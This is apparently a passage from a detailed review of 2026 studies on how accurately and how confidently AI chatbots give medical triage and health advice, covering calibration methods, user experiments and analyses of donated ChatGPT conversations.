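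Across all the vignettes written in a patient's words, 60% of the free-text answers made their advice to seek more urgent care depend on facts the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Such conditional advice works well for a patient who has a glucose meter and follows instructions, but is less safe for one who is confused or alone.

The researchers also describe the free-text and letter answers as identical advice scored in two ways, but their experiment can't establish that. Each format produced a new response, so, as they acknowledge, the model may have recommended something different when it had to choose a letter. The test shows that measured accuracy depends on the format, but not how much of the difference comes from changed advice rather than scoring.

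*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which the answer format takes effect. It examined three small open models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a vignette was an emergency. The classifier was almost perfect (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00) on activity recorded while the model processed the patient's description. The format made no significant difference at that stage, as expected, because these models process text from left to right and the answer instructions came last. The emergency signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter, so a model can encode the urgency of a case and still lose some of that information when it answers. The format's effect on accuracy again varied. Free text raised the smallest model's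 score by 17 points and lowered a larger one's by 10.

### Which findings hold up

The 52% figure is not a reliable general rate of missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plainest version, and the six other models under-triaged in 17% of their responses to the same prompts. Overall accuracy varied much less, with ChatGPT Health choosing an acceptable letter for 80.0% of the 60 plain vignettes and the other models for 81.8%.

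The asthma case with test data is the best evidence of a real error. The six other models sent this patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, but ChatGPT Health did so in only three of 16. The format can't be the whole explanation, since the other models passed with it, but it could have affected ChatGPT Health more, as it did GPT-5.2 in the separate asthma experiment. However, ChatGPT Health's written explanations matched the letters it chose. It told the patient that the attack didn't appear immediately life-threatening and needed prompt evaluation, so it didn't pick the wrong letter after recommending an ambulance in words.

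The right answer for the asthma case is itself in dispute. A physician who reviewed a sample of the replication's free-text answers disagreed that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. In 15 contested answers, this physician's own choice of urgency fell within the original range only six times. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, and the physician was one of the replication's authors, so this doesn't overturn the judgement of three doctors using published guidelines. The objection is stronger for the version with symptoms only, because low oxygen and rising carbon dioxide make the case for the emergency department much better.

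The replication didn't cover the suicide banner or analyze stated confidence. The criticism about forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter applies less to the banner results, because the banner is separate from the answer, though the unusual prompt may have affected it too. All the ChatGPT Health results come from the January 2026 product, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini according to the researchers' log, so they don't show how the version released in July performs.

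OpenAI's objection assumes that the chatbot would get the missing facts in a real conversation, which depends partly on whether it asks for them. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, gave 11 models patient messages that revealed the facts in stages, and let the models answer freely. Even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models mainly asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right next step. They often recommended care too early instead. The figure is approximate, because GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and classified the answers, and the models never received replies to their own questions. But it suggests that removing the ban on questions wouldn't be enough. In one example, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT gave first aid advice, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance and several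 possible causes before asking whether the user could walk steadily.

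## Stated confidence when facts are missing

A chatbot that answers before it has the facts can still limit the harm by sounding unsure. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health sounded almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Other research from 2026 tests whether models lower their confidence when they have less information, and whether training can teach them to.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

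Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. The researchers prompted each model to choose an answer and state its confidence as a number. In one experiment, they replaced the right answer among the four options with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that option as correct.

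| Model | Accuracy, normal questions | Mean confidence, normal questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, right answer removed | Wrong with confidence above 80%, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
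| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

On normal questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and the other four models were overconfident. Mistral stated 99% confidence and was right half the time. Removing the right answer cut accuracy by amounts ranging from 26 points for Mistral to 64 points for GPT-5. Confidence fell by 12 points for GPT-5 and by less than five points for the other two OpenAI models, but rose for Llama and Mistral.

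GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 81% of these questions, more often than GPT-4o did. But it stated confidence above 80% in fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers, compared with more than two thirds for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral. A reader who acted only on GPT-5's confident answers would have avoided most of its mistakes. Llama's results are less reliable, because the paper lists more confident errors for it (82.8%) than errors of any kind (79.8%).

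The experiment is less relevant to patients than it sounds, because the researchers removed an answer option and left every fact about the case in place. If a question describes a textbook case of gout but the options don't include gout, the information is sufficient and the accurate reply is "none of these". A model that had worked out the diagnosis could not select it. This may be why GPT-5, the most accurate model on normal questions, chose "insufficient information" less often than GPT-4o. The result shows that models tend to pick something from a list, often with high confidence, but not how they would respond to a patient who forgot to mention a symptom.

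In another experiment, the researchers kept all the options and added warnings to the questions. These ranged from a note that some details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Accuracy barely changed, since the questions were as complete as before, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have barely changed too. GPT-5's confidence stayed at about 80%. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o mini's confidence fell from 90% to 86%, and its share of confident errors fell from 24.8% to 16.2%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the warnings did not meaningfully reduce any model's confidence.

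The researchers also looked at the probability that four of the models computed internally for the letter they chose. After the right answer was gone, Llama's internal probability averaged 28%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options, but its stated confidence averaged 97%. Its stated confidence therefore didn't reflect the uncertainty in its internal probability. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no such internal uncertainty, with probabilities of 88% and 91% even though they were right less than 40% of the time.

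The stated numbers are also somewhat artificial. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that people don't normally ask a chatbot how confident it is, and that its ordinary wording may be better or worse calibrated than a number given on request.

### Lists of possible causes

Giving a model the facts in stages comes closer to a patient's situation. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions followed the order of a real workup, starting with the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis) and moving on to the right tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each model went through every case three times, and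 medical students scored the answers.

The models did worst at the start, on differential diagnosis, where the failure rate (the share of questions a model did not answer fully correctly) often exceeded 80%. 2 Minute Medicine, which summarizes research for doctors, reports that the rate exceeded 80% for all 21 models, though the paper's own wording is less firm. But Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where several of the researchers work, reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

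Rao and colleagues argue that doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down as facts come in, whereas language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. In medicine this error is called premature closure, and doctors make it too. For example, a doctor or chatbot might diagnose reflux in someone with burning behind the breastbone without asking whether the pain also comes on when they climb stairs, which could point to a heart problem. Premature closure would also explain overconfidence, because a model that considers only one cause doesn't divide its confidence among several.

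However, the failure rate can't establish that this is what happened. As the physician Peter Attia notes, the scoring gave no partial credit. A response failed if it left out one correct condition or included one incorrect condition. A model that selected every condition would fail any question with a wrong option, even though it had done the opposite of closing too early.

An all-or-nothing rule is also much harsher on long lists. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole list right with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and fails about 80% of the time. A final diagnosis is usually a single condition, so the rule has little effect on scores there.

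The weakness is smaller, but still present, in overall accuracy, which is a more lenient measure. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, which is possible alongside such failure rates only if partly correct lists earned some credit. On that measure, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. The 80% failure rate is too strict as a measure of danger because it counts a list that omits a rare, harmless cause of chest pain, and is still useful, the same as one that omits a heart attack, which could be fatal.

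The study had no doctors answer the same questions, so it can't show that doctors would have produced better lists. It also didn't measure stated confidence. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may understate what some of the models can do. The cases are public and may have been in the training data, which would overstate it. Still, all the models were weakest at the first stage, with no examination or test results, and a person typing symptoms at home is always at that stage.

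### Fifty questions prone to misinformation

Many health questions don't involve a particular patient. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested five chatbots on such questions in February 2025 and published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Reviewers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

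These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and wrote questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* acknowledges that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The examples in Hedrih's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (2026) range from the yes-or-no question "Does 5G cause cancer?" to the open-ended "Which supplements are best for overall health?"

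BMJ Group describes the chatbots' answers as consistently confident, with few caveats or disclaimers. Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. But confidence is sometimes appropriate, as with the question about 5G, where the right answer is a plain no. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that the researchers also criticized hedging that gave a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

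Reports differ on how badly Grok, the worst performer, did. BMJ Group states that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, whereas ScienceAlert reports that 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT. ScienceAlert's version is more plausible because the overall quality of the answers did not differ significantly among the five chatbots. If Grok had produced 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, the other four would have averaged only five each.

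The versions tested are also old, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported on newer chatbots answering patients' questions about respiratory health. ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically acceptable 88% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash's 81% and Grok 4.1's 74%. Major safety errors occurred in 3% to 10% of answers. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress, but half is clearly too high as a general estimate of how often today's chatbots give problematic answers.

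### How training can reward certainty

A language model first learns to predict text, and at this stage its internal probabilities can be fairly well calibrated. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good replies (instruction tuning) and on people's comparisons of replies, so that it learns to produce the kind they prefer (preference training). In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) blame these two steps for overconfidence in medical models, because they say the steps increase a model's accuracy but increase its confidence more.

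One proposed cause is training on people's preferences. A person comparing two medical answers often can't check which is right, and a firm answer reads better than a hesitant one. If people tend to choose the firm one, training rewards the model for sounding sure whether or not it is correct. Scoring can have a similar effect. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. Tahermazandarani and colleagues offer a related explanation for their results, which is that models train mostly on questions that have an answer and get little explicit training in when to decline.

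The evidence for this explanation is less direct than Tang and Chen suggest. One of the two 2024 studies they cite, by Xiong and colleagues, compared ways of asking finished models for their confidence. It documents overconfidence well, but identifying the cause requires comparing the same model before and after a training step. A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues bears more directly on the question. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that internal probabilities become less reliable after training on human feedback. But Tian and colleagues also found that the confidence such models state when asked is often better calibrated than those probabilities. The loss of reliability in the internal probabilities therefore doesn't fully explain why a chatbot's words sound too sure.

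Training models to follow instructions does not always make them overconfident. All five models in *When Confidence Fails* had been trained this way, and on normal questions their confidence ranged from two points below their accuracy (GPT-5) to 49 points above it (Mistral).

Medical training might add to the problem, but the evidence is mixed. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, which is tuned for medicine, had an expected calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Molmo, a general model. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But MedVLM-R1, the best-calibrated model in the main comparison, is also a medical model, with an error of 0.26.

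*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models explained probabilities less often when the scenario was more severe or the user's words were anxious. Frightened people with serious symptoms especially need to know how uncertain an answer is.

### The Brier score

Changing the training reward can discourage bluffing. The best-known reward for this is based on the Brier score, which the weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

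Suppose a chatbot's diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, and the chatbot's penalty is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If it states 90%, the penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when the diagnosis is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it states 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible.

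| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column shows why the squaring matters. With a penalty equal to the plain gap, the chatbot does best by claiming complete certainty. Squaring makes a confident mistake so expensive that exaggeration no longer pays. In general, if the answer is right with probability p and the stated confidence is c, then:

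average penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The chatbot's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p.

Reporting confidence honestly is the model's best strategy here only if it can estimate p for each question. Wang and colleagues trained a mathematics model with a reward of this kind, and it lowered its penalty mostly by matching its average confidence to its average accuracy.

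### Training with the image blacked out

Senoglu and colleagues addressed this difficulty by training models on questions with the evidence removed. They made four versions of each of 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images: the original, one with a black image in place of the real one, one with different wrong answer options, and one with both changes. A small model answered every version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. If the model was right nine times with an X-ray and three times without it, it should state about 90% confidence in the first case and 30% in the second.

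Besides the Brier penalty, the researchers added three terms. The first pulled confidence toward 50% unless there was good reason to move it. The second made confidence change with accuracy when evidence was removed. The third kept the model from losing its ability to answer while it learned to judge its own answers.

They tested the method on two models. The results for MedGemma, a four-billion-parameter medical model from Google, were:

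| Test set | Accuracy after training | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same kind as in training) | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

Average calibration error across the three sets fell from 0.416 to 0.155. For the other model, Qwen2-VL, it fell from 0.558 to 0.169. Before training, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on the hardest set was close to 99%, but it got only 20% of the questions right.

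The averages combine two very different results. On the first test set, MedGemma's calibration got slightly worse, but its confidence became a very good indicator of which answers were right. On the hardest set, its confidence came much closer to its accuracy but still predicted which answers were right no better than chance. A doctor would learn that the model is unreliable on such questions, which is useful, but not which answers to check.

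Training with missing evidence seems to have mattered. When the researchers left out the penalty that tied confidence to the available evidence, MedGemma's AUROC on the first test set dropped by about a fifth, even though its calibration error improved.

Tang and Chen's model receives a list of options and gives each one a probability, rather than writing an answer followed by a confidence figure. They compared it with a text-writing version built on the same base model, and measured how far stated probabilities strayed from observed accuracy. On three of four kinds of task, their model's error was between 9 and 126 times smaller, with similar accuracy. On the fourth, counting cells, the text-writing version made smaller errors. But their model also had an extra trained component and more detailed feedback for each image, so the gain may not come only from the change in output. The method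 also needs a fixed list of options, which a patient describing chest pain doesn't supply.

Telling a model to be careful does much less. Du and colleagues warned models that they would be punished for confident errors. This lowered LLaVA-Med's calibration error only from 0.44 to 0.42 and raised the error of the three other models. When the researchers also challenged the model's answer and had a second language model reassess its confidence, LLaVA-Med's error fell to 0.26. Its AUROC was still only 0.55, so even the reassessed confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

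All these experiments used fairly small models and mostly questions with a fixed set of answers. A chatbot's reply to a patient may contain a correct diagnosis, a doubtful explanation and a wrong dose, so it is much less clear what a single confidence figure would refer to or how to score it.

### Whether readers notice doubt

Better calibration helps patients only if they notice how sure an answer sounds. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Some replies were firm and others tentative. Tone had little influence, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way.

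Accuracy had a larger effect on trust, which was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong. Readers could therefore detect some errors, but 27% agreed that the inaccurate advice about chest pain was accurate, as did 36% for the headache and 11% for heartburn. Among these five problems, people were misled more often about two potentially dangerous symptoms than about a familiar one.

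The survey is weak evidence that tone never matters. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and tone, accuracy and disclaimers didn't vary independently, so tentative replies could also differ from firm ones in other ways. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, and participants only reported what they would do. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes contrary research, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected both how much people trusted a model and how much they relied on it. It also notes that confidence percentages have helped people decide when to trust older AI systems, although many find them hard to interpret and act on.

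In an experiment on health questions, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that people who saw warnings about the risks of language models trusted them less on every measure than people who saw no warning, but were just as confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. A general warning applies equally to good and bad answers, so it doesn't help a reader tell which ones to doubt.

A more specific expression of doubt could help, but it also takes more work to interpret. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that in a long answer, people still have to work out which uncertain parts matter to them and what to do about each. Someone with chest pain who reads "This could be something else" at the end of ten paragraphs can't tell whether the doubt is about the diagnosis or the advice to stay at home.

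In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), many participants verified answers to medical questions even when they had no information about the model's uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. The study's interface displayed verification tools prominently, which probably encouraged them. Others trusted the answers and checked nothing. Some of those who did see uncertainty information noticed that it didn't always match the quality of the answers, and became less willing to rely on it. Poorly calibrated uncertainty information can therefore lead people to ignore all such information, even when it is justified.

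## Real users: the Oxford experiment and donated conversations

In most of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the patient's message and judged the reply. At home, someone without medical training chooses which symptoms to mention, interprets the answer and decides what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested that full sequence in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

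### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a control group

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to play the patients. They randomly assigned some to one of three chatbots, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The rest were a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. All of them were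 seeking a diagnosis and triage advice, so the experiment tested accuracy and communication, not unrequested claims.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
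| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% |

People using these chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, though the paper's summary describes their result only as no better than the control group's. If about a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, those odds mean that about 47% of the control group did.

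The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. Poor communication explains less of this result, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

The gap between 95% and 34% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost when people used the chatbots. An answer counted as correct if it named any one relevant condition, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups. But none of the participants was actually ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or less clearly than a volunteer paid £2.25.

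### Where the information was lost

Participants didn't always tell the chatbot everything in the scenario. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time when a participant described it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about these details, and developers have since tried to train chatbots to do the same.

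An even larger loss came after the chatbot had replied. Relevant conditions appeared in 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the people who saw a relevant suggestion named one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better at picking out the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

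Participants might have done better if the chatbots had sounded more confident about their right suggestions than their wrong ones. At least one participant relied on how sure the chatbot sounded, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The experiment didn't measure whether the chatbots were right more often when they sounded confident.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, a chatbot focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Thirty conversations are too few to show which kind of mistake is most common.

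In one example, two people described the same brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told the second person to seek emergency care and the first to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But the detail missing from the first person's message matters, because a sudden, severe headache is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. It was reasonable for GPT-4o to respond more urgently when it had that detail. Its advice to the first person was still dangerous, since a terrible headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis. Asking how the headache started would probably have brought out the missing fact. Instead, GPT-4o gave advice that was safe only if the cause was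 harmless, and it had no good reason to assume that from the message.

### What simulated patients miss

Other common chatbot tests did not predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

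The Oxford researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than people did. They also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The scenarios in which simulated patients had trouble naming a relevant condition were not the ones in which people had trouble. This is a reason for caution about any test in which an AI model writes the patient's messages.

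Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming the condition and no better at choosing care.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether people using them would do better. The tested models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with diagnosis, but models that ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly might help more. In a 2026 experiment with the much newer GPT-5.4, users still left out much of its good advice, but they were doctors, so the result can't update the figures for the public.

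### More than 15,000 donated conversations

Volunteers with invented illnesses may not ask what real users ask. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, examined real conversations instead. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, from December 2022 to February 2026. A program on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health, and these came from 754 people.

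Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each reply an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score was based on how likely the reply was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards, such as a warning or a referral. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply, and the researchers classed scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

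By that standard, 21.5% of health conversations in India were high-risk, 22.3% in Brazil, 20.6% in Nigeria and 26.3% in Pakistan. Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country. The risk was concentrated in questions that resemble a visit to the doctor:

| Subject of the conversation | High-risk share, range across the four countries |
|---|---|
| A known condition and its care | 39.8–47.7% |
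| Symptoms and health concerns | 33.4–40.3% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 22.7–34.3% |
| General health information | 7.9–11.9% |

Between 52% and 62% of the people who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. This is higher than the rate per conversation largely because most people had several health conversations. If 22% of conversations are high-risk and the risks are independent, someone with the median of five health conversations has a 71% chance of at least one high-risk conversation.

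A high-risk rating doesn't necessarily mean the reply was wrong. A correct reply can lose points for leaving out a warning, and a score of 3 means only "somewhat unsafe". The donors were online workers willing to sell their chat histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the risk for all ChatGPT users in these countries or elsewhere.

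### Unsafe diagnoses

One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and sorted them by what had gone wrong. A conversation could fall into more than one group. Incorrect or harmful advice appeared in 47.7%, and 43.8% lacked a referral to a professional. Unsafe diagnosis appeared in 32 (25%). This group includes replies that offered or encouraged a diagnosis from symptoms, images or lab reports without adequate safeguards, if the mistake could cause significant harm.

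In the paper's example of an unsafe diagnosis, ChatGPT advised diet and exercise for someone with severe anemia, whose hemoglobin was 6.6, a level at which hospitals often consider a blood transfusion. The more dangerous part of this reply was probably that it understated the urgency, because someone who thinks better food will solve the problem may not seek urgent treatment. Another reply listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion, which can be a sign of heart disease. Both replies were too reassuring, whereas complaints about unrequested diagnoses are usually about chatbots that find too much wrong.

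The 25% figure doesn't show how many of these diagnoses users had asked for, because the researchers didn't sort them that way. It also can't be converted into a rate for all health conversations. The 128 conversations came from a sample of 400, so 32% of that sample was high-risk, compared with about 22% of the full collection. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so the sample probably overrepresents high-risk conversations.

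### What the user had said before

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also tested whether the judge would rate the same reply as less safe if they gave it more information about the user. They used a model to compile a health profile from everything the person had written in earlier conversations, which they could do for 5,657 conversations from 427 people. With the profile, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country.

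About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk, while 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became safe, depending on the country. Fitness advice changed most, with its high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 points. In one case from India, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises to someone who wanted to tone their muscles. The judge first gave the advice a 6, noting only a minor risk of injury from poor form. But the user's profile included surgery on the small intestine, after which heavy lifting can cause a hernia at the incision. With that information, the judge lowered the score to 1.

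A safe reply to this user would have included a medical warning they hadn't requested, and the surgery they had disclosed would have been a good basis for it.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The second set of instructions told the judge to look for vulnerabilities in the profile, which could lower scores even when a vulnerability had little to do with the advice. The researchers checked for this by comparing the three underlying ratings, which were defined the same way in both rounds. The judge rated harm as more likely and more severe in the second round, and safeguards as less adequate. This makes the result more credible, but the instruction to look for vulnerabilities could have affected all three ratings. A stronger check would be to repeat the scoring with another person's profile and see how much of the increase remained.

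It's also not clear how much of this information ChatGPT had when it replied. The researchers describe the profiles as information the model could plausibly have had. But the conversations go back to 2022, when ChatGPT couldn't carry information from one conversation to the next. For those early replies, the increase shows what a better-informed adviser would have done differently, not that ChatGPT disregarded information it had.

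### Whether newer versions were riskier

Surprisingly, the high-risk share rose with successive versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. The comparison uses the 14,420 health conversations in which a single major model gave all the replies.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
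| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The increase wasn't steady, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 had nearly the same rates. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as breaking the trend in India and Nigeria but not in Brazil or Pakistan. But its rate was lower than GPT-5.1's in all four countries, by 13 points in Pakistan. These rates are rough because GPT-5.2 answered only 30 to 282 of the conversations in each country, but they don't support the idea that each new version is riskier than the last.

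The questions may have become harder over the same period. People who first tried ChatGPT in 2023 with general questions may have trusted it with lab results and prescriptions by 2025. The trend persisted when the researchers compared conversations on the same type of subject, but one type, "symptoms and health concerns", includes both a mild cough and chest pain. It also persisted among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. Of their conversations, 19.0% were high-risk with GPT-5, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. A change in who was using ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, but the same person can ask about more serious problems later.

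The scoring could also have produced some of the increase. Because a conversation gets the score of its worst reply, longer conversations are more likely to count as high-risk. If each reply has a 3% chance of a low score, a conversation with three replies has about a 9% chance of being high-risk, and one with ten has a 26% chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations, so the rate could rise even if no individual reply became less safe. Comparing the scores of single replies would separate the effect of conversation length from any change in the safety of the replies.

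The judge may also have treated versions differently, for example by finding more to criticize in longer and more specific answers. The researcher who read the 128 high-risk conversations found a concrete problem in every one. That supports the judge's high-risk ratings, but the researcher wasn't described as a clinician and didn't look for dangerous replies the judge had missed. If the judge overlooked more problems in GPT-3.5's answers than in GPT-5.1's, the real trend would be smaller than the measured one.

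Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. Even that is too strong if the questions became harder. But the data do give good reason to doubt that better benchmark scores automatically made ordinary health conversations safer.

### NOHARM and the advice that models leave out

Doctors had a larger role in scoring NOHARM, a test of medical advice introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) and revised in July 2026. It uses 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model can make an error of commission by recommending a harmful action or an error of omission by leaving out a beneficial one. An error counts as severe only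 if all three physicians who rated that action considered the potential harm severe.

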